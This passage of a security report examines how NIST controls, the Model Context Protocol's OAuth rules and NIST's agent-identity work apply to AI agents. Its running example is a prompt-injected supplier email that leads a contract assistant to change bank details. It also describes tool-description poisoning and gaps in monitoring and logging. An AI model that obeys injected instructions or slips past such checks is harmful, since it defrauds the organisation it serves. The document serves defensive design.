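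The control could also govern information coming in. The firm's policy might require confirmation before an account number from an outside email reaches the payment records. AC-4 allows such a policy but doesn't require it, and an organisation worried about leaks may never consider it.

Some practitioners have published their own readings of the controls. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), a design pattern for the community site Open Security Architecture, applies 33 controls from 14 families to agents. It extends AC-4 to retrieval, so that an agent helping a junior analyst could not fetch board-level strategy documents from a shared store. This is a sensible use of the control, but the pattern often uses "requires" for such measures when NIST's wording only allows them.

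### Least privilege and least functionality: AC-6 and CM-7

AC-6 limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". An engineer can list the calls a conventional invoicing program makes by reading its code, but the contract assistant chooses its calls as it works. An administrator who can't predict those calls may grant every permission that any task could need, so the assistant has permission to change bank details even when it is only looking up a delivery date. Granting permissions separately for each task would fit AC-6 better, but other software would then have to establish which task is under way, because a hostile email may have misled the model.

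Aurelius and Vitruvius also use AC-6 to cap an agent's calls, running time and costs. The AC-6 control statement concerns access and doesn't mention budgets. Such caps could stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they would have to be very tight to prevent a fraud that needs only two tool calls.

CM-7 requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only essential capabilities, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services that the organisation has listed. The firm could remove any tool that lets the assistant browse the web or run code. This works well for capabilities that the assistant never needs, but it sometimes needs the tool for changing bank details.

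The moderate baseline also includes enhancement CM-7(5), which blocks all software not on an approved list. That stops an attacker from running a new program on the assistant's server. The instruction in the supplier's email changes what the assistant does much as a new program would, but the list does not apply to it because it is not software.

### Service identity: IA-9

IA-9 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate the services and applications on its list before they communicate with users, devices or other services. If the firm lists the contract assistant, the payment system must identify it as a distinct service, not as the clerk.

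No baseline includes IA-9, so an organisation can satisfy even the high baseline without it. It would then rely on IA-2, which every baseline includes. IA-2 requires the organisation to identify each employee uniquely and link that identity to any process acting for her. The assistant could then appear in the payment system only under the clerk's name. In another project, NIST has taken up the question of separate identities for agents.

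Like the workload identities in SP 800-207A, IA-9 doesn't cover the origin of each instruction. The firm's model supplier may also replace the model behind the service with a newer version that chooses different actions, while the service keeps its name and certificate.

### Records: AU-2, AU-12 and AU-10

AU-2 requires an organisation to decide which types of event to log and to explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents. AU-12 requires the system to generate the records, which under AU-3 must include what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the people or other entities involved.

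Logging every tool call the contract assistant makes would still leave the supplier's email out of the records. AU-2 lets the firm also log each addition to the prompt and record which messages and passages the prompt contained. The explanation AU-2 requires is useful here, because a firm that logs only payments would struggle to say how an investigator could find the email. Logging full prompts would give investigators more information, but it would also copy confidential contracts into the logs.

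NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The results could lead to changes in SP 800-92, NIST's guide to log management, on subjects including provenance and forensic evidence.

AU-10 goes further and calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of one, performed certain actions. A digital signature could prove that the assistant submitted the new account number and, if the assistant was working under the clerk's authority, that a process acting for her made the change. But she could truthfully say that she neither ordered the change nor knew about it. Conventional non-repudiation assumes that proof of the act is evidence of the person's intention, and that assumption fails when a model chooses the action.

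### Monitoring: SI-4

SI-4 requires an organisation to monitor a system for attacks and signs of possible attacks, identify unauthorised connections and use, and analyse anomalies. The firm could monitor the assistant's network traffic, tool calls and retrieval requests.

Aurelius and Vitruvius propose more specific alarms for agents, under a related control on continuous monitoring. One goes off when an agent uses three times its expected number of tokens, and another when it contacts an address for the first time. Both are practical ways to catch a runaway agent or an unusual data transfer. The bank-details fraud would set off neither alarm. It also doesn't fit SI-4's phrase "unauthorized use", because the assistant has permission for both calls. To catch the fraud, the firm would have to monitor combinations of events, such as an email from outside followed within minutes by a new account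 number and a payment.

### The overlay project

NIST could address many of these problems in an overlay, since an overlay may set parameters, rewrite a control or add one that the baselines lack. On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of overlays, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. In the multi-agent use case, the agents coordinate their actions (NIST, *COSAiS Use Cases*).

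The planned method is to define a use case, assess its security risks, select and tailor controls for those risks, and compare the result with the controls that an organisation already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev placed retrieval-augmented generation in the generative-AI use case, which covers models that run on the organisation's premises or with an outside supplier. They listed indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources among the risks. The contract assistant both retrieves documents and acts, so it would need the generative-AI overlay as well as the one for agents.

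They expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software. That is convincing for the servers, networks and accounts around a model, and organisations that already use SP 800-53 would not have to start again. It is less convincing for controls written on the assumption that a process does what its user wants.

The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop on 14 January 2026. It covers predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from past data, and uses two examples: forecasting when equipment will need maintenance, and screening job applicants' CVs. The outline also sets out the planned series of NIST Interagency Reports:

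- NISTIR 8605, overview and methodology
- NISTIR 8605A, predictive AI
- NISTIR 8605B, generative AI
- NISTIR 8605C, controls for AI developers
- NISTIR 8605D, single agents and systems of several agents

Volume D combines two of the original five use cases and comes last in the planned order of release.

The outline covers eleven sample controls and leaves the required wording of all of them unchanged. For ten, it changes only the discussion. For the eleventh, on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests values for a parameter. If volume D took the same approach, it could explain how to interpret "on behalf of" for an agent, but it would not change the requirement itself.

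NIST's discussion of AC-6 includes AI agents among the non-human identities to which least privilege applies. NIST suggests that organisations consider separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, for the services that run a model and for the agents that monitor it. It also expects the permissions of people and software to change as a system moves through training, deployment and maintenance. The contract assistant's access needs can change faster than that, even between two invoices on the same afternoon.

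Of the nine controls in the table, the outline lists AC-3, AC-6, AU-2 and SI-4 for inclusion. AC-4, AU-12 and CM-7 belong to the moderate baseline, which the outline assumes the organisation has already implemented. IA-9 and AU-10 are in neither group. The list is unfinished, and NIST invited reviewers to propose additions and to question the assumption about the baseline. Volume D should include IA-9 and AU-10, because IA-9 concerns which service made a request and AU-10 concerns what an organisation can later prove about it.

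The outline's passage on unauthorised commands would also need rewriting before it could apply to agents. It recommends that systems parse incoming data for commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This may work for sensor readings sent to a predictive model, but David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection for language models. His example was also a system for screening CVs.

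The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, according to the questions and answers on its website. The January outline moved the drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June 2026. Drafts of the other volumes were to follow through 2026 and 2027, with the whole series complete in 2027 if resources allowed. On 2 December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline and no draft for agents. A final version in 2027 looks optimistic, since three volumes are planned ahead of volume D.

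A finished overlay would not be binding by itself, because NIST states that organisations are not required to use the overlays. In the meantime, federal agencies must still apply the underlying catalogue to their agents and interpret each control for themselves.

### From "AI" to "SI"

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed COSAiS to COSIS, short for Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, citing an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the older term no longer reflects what the technology can do.

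MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order uses "super intelligence" (SI) for the same technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. A simple model that predicts equipment failures is therefore an SI system in NIST's new vocabulary, although the term usually means a machine that far exceeds human ability. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and assess whether existing laws should change.

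Agencies don't have to change documents they have already issued, and NIST hasn't changed its earlier publications. The renamed project page therefore links to an outline that uses "AI" throughout, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both names. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

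### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST has also begun adapting its Cybersecurity Framework for AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. NIST released a preliminary draft of the adaptation, the Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), on 16 December 2025. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome, the draft adds considerations for AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3.

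The profile is meant to apply to agents along with other AI systems, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. An agent's permissions fall under the framework's Protect function, which calls for organisations to manage and review access according to least privilege and separation of duties. Monitoring falls under Detect, whose outcomes include watching software, the environments it runs in and its data for harmful events. These outcomes are broader than the controls in SP 800-53, so a firm could use them to justify logging the contract assistant's prompts or to argue that its existing payment logs are enough.

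Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may use it to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care. A firm whose agent paid a fraudster could therefore have to justify its conduct against the profile.

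## The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules

NIST has not finished its overlays for agents, but developers are already connecting agents to tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for linking language-model applications to outside tools and data. Programmers implement the specification directly in code, so its authorization rules affect which credentials an agent sends and which ones a tool accepts.

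### What the protocol connects

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a search function for a contract store. The host is the application that contains the language model, here the contract assistant. A component of the host, called the client, handles the connection to a server. The contract assistant might connect to three servers, one each for contracts, email and payments. Each server lists its tools with descriptions in ordinary language, and the model chooses from them. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which executes it and returns the result.

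In the current version, the headers of a call over the web contain the kind of request and the tool's name, as an example in Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* shows. The arguments, such as a supplier number or an account number, are in the body. A policy enforcement point could therefore block a particular tool without reading the body, but it would normally need the body to check the arguments.

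A local server runs on the user's computer and exchanges text with the client through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server receives requests over HTTP, the only transport the authorization rules cover.

### OAuth in one request

The rules build on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access to a service without sharing her password. Suppose the accounts clerk wants the contract assistant to read contracts. She is the user, and the assistant contains the client. The contract store is the resource server, because it holds the data the client requests. The firm's login service is the authorization server. It authenticates the clerk, gets her approval and issues an access token, which the client attaches to each request to the contract store.

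The token's scope defines what its holder may do, such as read contracts. Its audience is the service that should accept it. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the contract store can't distinguish the assistant from a thief who has copied its token.

### From refusal to token

The newest version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the flow, which works as follows for the contract assistant.

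1. The client asks the contract store for a document without a token. The store refuses with HTTP status 401, and its reply should name the scopes the client needs.
2. The client fetches a metadata file that names at least one authorization server. The format comes from RFC 9728, an internet standard for protected resource metadata. The refusal may give the file's address. Otherwise, the client tries standard locations on the store's website.
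3. The client fetches the login service's own metadata and checks that the issuer name in it matches the address it used. If they differ, it must discard the file.
4. The client obtains an identifier that the login service recognises, unless it already has one.
5. The client creates a one-time secret and opens the clerk's browser at the login service. Its request contains a value derived from the secret, the scopes it wants, and a `resource` parameter that names the contract store. This parameter, called a resource indicator, comes from RFC 8707.
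6. The clerk logs in and approves. The login service sends an authorization code back to the client through her browser. It should add its issuer name, which the client compares with the name it recorded earlier.
7. The client exchanges the code for an access token by sending the code, the original secret and the `resource` parameter again.
8. The client repeats its first request with the token. The contract store checks the token and returns the document.

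The one-time secret is part of a method called PKCE, which makes an intercepted authorization code useless to anyone who lacks the secret. The issuer comparison in step 6 stops a different attack, in which a malicious login service tricks a client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. PKCE can't prevent this because the client would send the secret to the attacker along with the code.

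Step 2 matters because the contract store and the login service may belong to different organisations. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) allows a resource server to list several authorization servers, and the client chooses which one to use. The client must keep its credentials for each authorization server separate.

For step 4, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three methods. If someone has registered the client with the login service in advance, the client should use that registration. Otherwise, it can use a client ID metadata document, a file on the client developer's website that gives the client's name and the addresses to which the login service may return codes. The file's web address is the client's identifier. The third method is dynamic registration, in which the client sends these details to the login service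 and automatically receives an identifier. The July 2026 version deprecates this method but keeps it for older login services.

The developers of the Model Context Protocol argued, when they proposed metadata documents, that trust could follow from control of a website's domain. A login service could accept clients only from domains it knows, and a client would not need to know each server beforehand. This works less well for programs on a laptop. According to the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an attacker's program on the same machine can present the genuine client's document and receive the authorization code. The user would see the genuine client's name on the approval page.

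### The contract assistant's token

A simplified token for reading contracts might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "firm's login service",
  "sub": "accounts clerk",
  "client_id": "contract assistant",
  "aud": "contract store",
  "scope": "contracts:read",
  "exp": "14:30 today"
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the client, the audience, the scope and the expiry time. A real token would contain the full web address of the contract store, and the login service would sign the token so that any change to the fields could be detected. MCP doesn't prescribe this format, and a server may use another method to confirm that a token was meant for it.

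Suppose an attacker has broken into the contract store. The store receives the token with every request, so the attacker can copy it and present it to the payments server. The payments server trusts the same login service, the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired. The scope check would stop the attacker in this example, but many services use broad scope names such as "read" or "full-access", which could let the token pass. The audience field still names the contract store, so the payments server must reject the token. Without this rule, a break-in at any service that shares the login service could expose the payments server.

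The audience check depends on the authorization server putting the right audience into the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that resource indicators bind a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports them. Whether or not it does, clients must send the `resource` parameter and servers must check the audience. Zuplo's *Authorization and tokens*, a software vendor's glossary, reports that several identity providers ignore the parameter. The resulting token may name the provider itself as the audience. A strict payments server would refuse that token and the connection would fail, which gives developers a reason to turn the check off.

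The check doesn't help if the attacker steals a token issued for the payments server. Authorization servers should therefore issue short-lived tokens, but MCP sets no maximum lifetime.

### Asking for more permission

Suppose the assistant's token for the payments server lets it read invoices and release payments, but not change bank details. When the model writes a call to change them, the server should refuse with status 403 and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with those in the refusal:

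$S_{new} = S_{old} \cup S_{challenge}$

The login service may ask the clerk to approve the extra scope. In the bank-details fraud, this would give her a chance to notice that the assistant has gone from checking an invoice to changing an account. But the request is for a scope and doesn't have to show the new account number, so she may well approve it. The extra scope then stays in the token, and the assistant could act on a second forged email without asking her again.

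Clients should request only the scopes they need. However, if a server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. *Security Best Practices* argues that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, so the login service and the user should decide. It also warns that users abandon approval pages with too many scopes, and that a broad token does more damage if stolen. Requesting every supported scope works only if developers keep the list short.

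### The ban on passing tokens through

The payments server may need to call another service, such as a bank's programming interface (API). MCP forbids it from forwarding the token it received from the assistant, even though this would save its developer work. Instead, the server uses a separate token from the bank's authorization server. It must also reject any token issued for another service.

*Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The payments server may limit how often a client can make requests, and a client could escape that limit by using the same token directly at the bank. The bank's logs might also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which would slow an investigation. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into any of them can use the token at the others.

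Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment can span several systems and organisations beyond the user and a single application. The ban keeps each token within one of the relationships between these parties. It doesn't specify how the second token should record that the payment began with the clerk and her assistant, which is left to token exchange and other delegation methods.

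### A confused deputy without a fooled model

The specification uses "confused deputy" for an attack on MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. For example, the firm might use such a proxy to reach an outside accounting service. The proxy uses one fixed identifier with the accounting service for every client's requests, but lets new clients register with the proxy dynamically.

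1. The clerk connects the contract assistant through the proxy and approves access on the accounting service's page. The service stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a client of his own with the proxy and gives an address he controls as the place to send codes.
3. He sends the clerk a link that starts the authorization flow for his client. She clicks it.
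4. The accounting service recognises the proxy's identifier and finds the cookie, so it skips the approval page and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now use the accounting service as the clerk.

The proxy acts like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the clerk's approval for someone she never approved. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the flow and holds the right secret.

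The remedy is a separate approval for each client. Before the proxy forwards anyone to the accounting service, it must show its own page with the client's name, the requested scopes and the address that will receive the authorization code. The clerk could then see that an unfamiliar program was asking for access. This attack needs no language model, and careful programming can prevent it. The supplier's email is a harder problem because the clerk did approve the contract assistant as a client.

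### What is mandatory

MCP marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY, but authorization as a whole is optional. A remote server that supports authorization should follow the OAuth rules, and most of the requirements apply only when OAuth is used. A server that asks for an API key instead is outside the OAuth rules, as Zuplo notes, but does not violate them. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) describes the July version as mandating OAuth 2.1. That is true of authorization servers in the OAuth flow, but a developer can still publish an MCP server with no authentication.

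| Measure | Force |
|---|---|
| Authorization of any kind | Optional |
| OAuth rules for remote servers that support authorization | Recommended |
| Publication of protected resource metadata by the server | Mandatory within the OAuth rules |
| PKCE and the `resource` parameter in the client's requests | Mandatory within the OAuth rules |
| Audience check by the server | Mandatory within the OAuth rules |
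| Forwarding a client's token to another service | Forbidden within the OAuth rules |
| Issuer name in the authorization server's reply | Recommended; the client must check it if present |
| Client ID metadata documents | Recommended |
| Short-lived access tokens and minimal scopes | Recommended |
| Dynamic registration | Optional and deprecated |

Some violations of the mandatory rules show up in normal use. If a server doesn't publish its metadata, for example, clients may be unable to find the login service and get a token. But a payments server that skips the audience check still works with every honest client, so an organisation that relies on the check has to test it. One test is to send the payments server a valid token for the contract store and confirm that the server refuses it.

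### What the rules leave out

Local servers should not follow the OAuth rules. They instead take credentials from their environment, the values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. A local server usually runs with all the permissions of the user who launched it, so a malicious one could read that user's files without any token. *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox.

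The rules also don't address whether a permitted call is wise, so the bank-details fraud can succeed without breaking any of them. *Security Best Practices* calls it a mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further checks in the server, but MCP doesn't require the firm to confirm a new account number.

The rules also do not cover the content of tool descriptions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, explains that models read these descriptions as trusted text, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. A server can also change a tool after the user has approved it. For example, the description of a currency converter might tell the model to include the latest contract price in every request. The OAuth flow authorizes the client to use the converter but does not check the description.

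The authorization pages don't require a log of tool calls, though *Security Best Practices* suggests logging each request for additional scopes. MCP's "Logging" feature sends a server's diagnostic messages to the client and isn't an audit trail. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates this feature and points developers to general logging tools. The July version also documents a way to carry trace identifiers between services, which could help an investigator connect a tool call to a later bank transfer.

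### Five versions in under two years

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the authorization rules up to November 2025. The last row of the table adds the main changes from July 2026.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No mandatory authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
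| June 2025 | Protected resource metadata, resource indicators and the audience check |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents preferred over dynamic registration |
| July 2026 | Check of the issuer name; client credentials tied to the server that issued them; dynamic registration deprecated |

In an example from the March 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (2025), one server both issued and accepted tokens. The June version made it easier to separate the two jobs, so a firm could use its existing login service for many MCP servers. This separation also makes the audience check so important.

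The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client an identifier to send back, such as a workflow number. According to SC Media, the internet company Akamai warned in June that attackers could manipulate such data to hijack workflows or reach other people's information. *Security Best Practices* prohibits servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity and recommends tying each identifier to the authenticated user. Akamai also warned that an attacker could put one request in the headers and another in the body to get past security controls. According to Google, the new rules have the server reject a request if its headers and body don't match.

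Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives some support for this. It found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, and 89.4% of them used the March 2025 version, which predates the mandatory audience check. But a server can support several versions, so the figure doesn't show how many lack the check.

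### How deployed servers authenticate

Zhou and colleagues carried out the larger of two studies of authentication on live servers. They found 28,715 candidate addresses in FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet-connected systems. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100, all but one were MCP servers.

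Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key. The researchers examined a random selection of the servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

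The team also tested how well servers implemented OAuth. From the 1,118 servers that supported dynamic registration, it removed duplicates, broken servers and those behind strict company access controls, leaving 119. The researchers connected to each with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic and sent altered requests, such as a registration with an attacker's return address. They confirmed 325 flaws by hand and found at least one on every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers.

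The result is alarming for servers of this kind, but the 119 servers studied are less than 5% of those with OAuth, and the selection favoured servers that let unknown clients register. Servers with pre-registered clients or strict company controls may do better. The study's nine types of flaw don't include a missing audience check, so its results don't show how many servers would accept a token issued for another service.

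Padilla, an independent researcher, collected addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, including software directories and internet scans. He confirmed 640 MCP servers, tested 414 of them with a tool that probes for ten classes of vulnerability, and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found a much lower share, about 70%. The two samples came from different sources, and servers that accept connections from anyone are the easiest to test, which may explain part of the difference. Some servers without OAuth may still have required an API key, so the share open to anyone may be well below 91.8%.

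Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the developers, including ways to send commands to a server's database. Of the 464 servers he confirmed in his third round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. He also reports 687 tools that can run commands on the server's machine without access controls. Censys had published the same number for services with system control functions, so his figure may not be a separate measurement.

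### The maintainers' response

The maintainers' changes to the specification address some of these problems. They had already demoted dynamic registration in November 2025, and they deprecated it two months after Zhou and colleagues' study appeared, although they don't mention the study in the list of changes. The Model Context Protocol blog lists "authorization hardening" among the main features of the July version. Under the project's new policy, a deprecated feature remains available for at least twelve months, so login services can keep offering dynamic registration until at least the summer of 2027.

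Carleton (2026), a core maintainer, describes repeated approval requests as one of the community's biggest problems with MCP in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. An optional extension, stable since June 2026, lets an organisation manage access to MCP servers through its own login system, so that employees can reach all of them after logging in once. Its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta, which sells login systems.

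The extension could encourage more firms to adopt OAuth by making it less tedious to use. It would also let the firm withdraw the contract assistant's access to the payments server in one place. But an administrator who set up the connection months earlier would decide whether to grant that access, instead of the clerk, who knows which invoice she is working on.

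## NIST's project on agent identity and delegated authority

MCP does not specify how a program at the end of a chain of programs should learn who started a request and how much of that person's authority it has received. NIST is studying these questions in a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to building them.

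### The concept paper

In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed the project and listed five areas of interest.

1. Identification: access management systems should distinguish agents from people, and handle both actions that need a person's approval and fully autonomous ones.
2. Authorization: OAuth and policy-based access control would govern how agents receive rights and how systems enforce them.
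3. Access delegation: a link between an agent and a particular user would keep someone accountable for what the agent does.
4. Logging and transparency: a link between each action and the agent's own identity would let the organisation see what the agent did and what came of it.
5. Tracking data flows: the provenance of prompts and other inputs would inform decisions about what the agent may do.

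The last area matters most for the bank-details fraud, because it would give the policy engine the input it lacked. However, none of the standards that Booth and colleagues list records where a piece of text came from. They list MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect (which adds information about the user's login to OAuth), SPIFFE, SCIM and NGAC, the last three of which are covered below. They also plan to apply SP 800-207 and two other NIST guidelines, on digital identity and on protecting tokens. NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on token protection on 15 September.

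The paper consists mostly of questions. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or change with each task? What counts as strong authentication for an agent? How can an organisation define least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do? How might an agent convey the intent of an action, and how can a log tie that action to a person's approval? How can organisations prevent prompt injection, and limit the damage once it has happened? The paper offered no answers at this stage and left open whether the NCCoE would build a demonstration.

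The paper excludes RAG and systems that use only a language model and its training data, without giving a reason. The contract assistant is still in scope because it gathers context from other systems and then acts, which fits the paper's description of an agentic architecture. A chatbot that only searched the same contracts would be out of scope, although it could show an employee a contract she has no right to read. The paper's question about whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources applies equally to that chatbot.

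The project also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST wanted to begin with agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they reach. Its possible use cases are everyday office work, security analysis and software development. If the supplier used its own agent to negotiate with the contract assistant, that agent would be out of scope. The supplier's email would still count as an input, and the project might track its provenance.

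### The comments and the ten tenets

The comment period ran until 2 April 2026. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk abstract. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper and leads NIST's digital identity programme, has also given a figure of around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). He said standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE starts this kind of work. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need a new kind of standard or extensions of existing ones, but more favoured extensions.

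Some organisations have published their submissions to NIST. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, proposed giving each agent's running environment both an identity and a set of capabilities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, answered a separate NIST request about agent security. It warned that users and agents expect finer control than identity systems now provide, and called that layer "still maturing". Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

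NIST has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had the status "Soliciting Comments" and listed a draft project description among future steps. The NCCoE now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed deadline.

The project's most substantial result so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a blog post by Booth and three co-authors that NIST published on 27 October. Biometric Update reports that its ten tenets call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also call for people to become involved as the stakes rise, and for the agent to be unable to alter the record of its actions. The tenets cover consumer as well as enterprise uses,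 which takes the project beyond the concept paper's initial scope. NIST acknowledges that existing standards don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations in both settings, followed by a voluntary practice guide in its SP 1800 series.

### A program, a running copy or a task

An identity for "the contract assistant" could refer to the program that the firm installs and updates, to one running copy of the program, or to one copy's work on a single invoice. If 200 copies are running at the end of the month and an attacker hijacks one, a firm that identifies only the program can't block that copy without blocking the other 199. Giving each copy its own identity lets the firm isolate the hijacked one. An identity for each task also lets permissions expire as soon as the invoice is paid.

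The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the contract assistant, the process would work as follows.

1. An administrator registers a rule with the SPIRE server. For example, a process that runs under a certain system account, from a certain software package, may receive the name `finance/contract-assistant`.
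2. A small SPIRE program on the assistant's machine proves to the server which machine it is on, perhaps with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the assistant starts, it asks the local SPIRE program for an identity. It doesn't present a password.
4. The local program finds out from the operating system which process is asking, and compares that process with the rule.
5. If they match, the assistant receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name. SPIRE replaces it before it expires.

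Steps 2 to 4, called attestation, remove the need to store a secret key in the assistant's files, where an attacker could find it. But every copy that matches the rule normally gets the same name, so SPIFFE usually identifies the program and gives little information about the task. An administrator can write narrower rules to change this.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to signatures of its current code and model. Other systems would check these signatures at every critical operation. The checks would reveal that a model had been replaced, which a service certificate alone does not, but they wouldn't reveal a forged email in the prompt.

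The firm also has to create and remove the assistant's accounts in the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard format for the messages that do this. When the firm retires the assistant, the firm's identity system can send each service a message to disable the account, so nobody has to remember to disable all three by hand. Booth and colleagues note that SCIM neither authenticates an agent nor authorises its requests.

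Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes work by the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, on the risks of agent credentials. These risks include identities that outlive their agents and "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its level of trust stays the same. SCIM can help with the first risk if someone tells the identity system that the agent is gone. It is less suitable for agents that exist for only a few seconds, since creating and deleting accounts in several systems could take longer than the task.

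### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose the firm has moved its payments to a second agent, and Alice, the accounts clerk, asks the contract assistant to check and pay an invoice. The assistant calls the payments agent, which calls the bank interface, a program the firm runs to send orders to its bank.

In impersonation, the assistant uses Alice's login or a token that names only her, so every system treats its requests as hers and it can do anything she can. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and uses part of Alice's authority. The systems it calls can see both names.

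Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, gives a practical rule for choosing identities in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business should act under its own name, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. An agent that changes an engineer's infrastructure should have its own identity and attach the engineer's to each request. It may then do only what both are allowed to do:

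$P_{effective} = P_{user} \cap P_{agent}$

This rule protects the salary records in the earlier example and stops an agent from inheriting all of its user's access, but it still allows the bank-details fraud.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, provides a way to record delegation. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an article from the consultancy, includes it in a design for agents. When the payments agent receives Alice's request from the assistant, it sends the login service two credentials. The subject token is the token that came with the request, and shows that the authority comes from Alice. The actor token identifies the payments agent. The login service checks both, applies the firm's policy and issues a new token for the bank interface:

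```
{
  "iss": "firm's login service",
  "sub": "Alice",
  "aud": "bank interface",
  "scope": "payments:release",
  "exp": "14:07 today",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "contract assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

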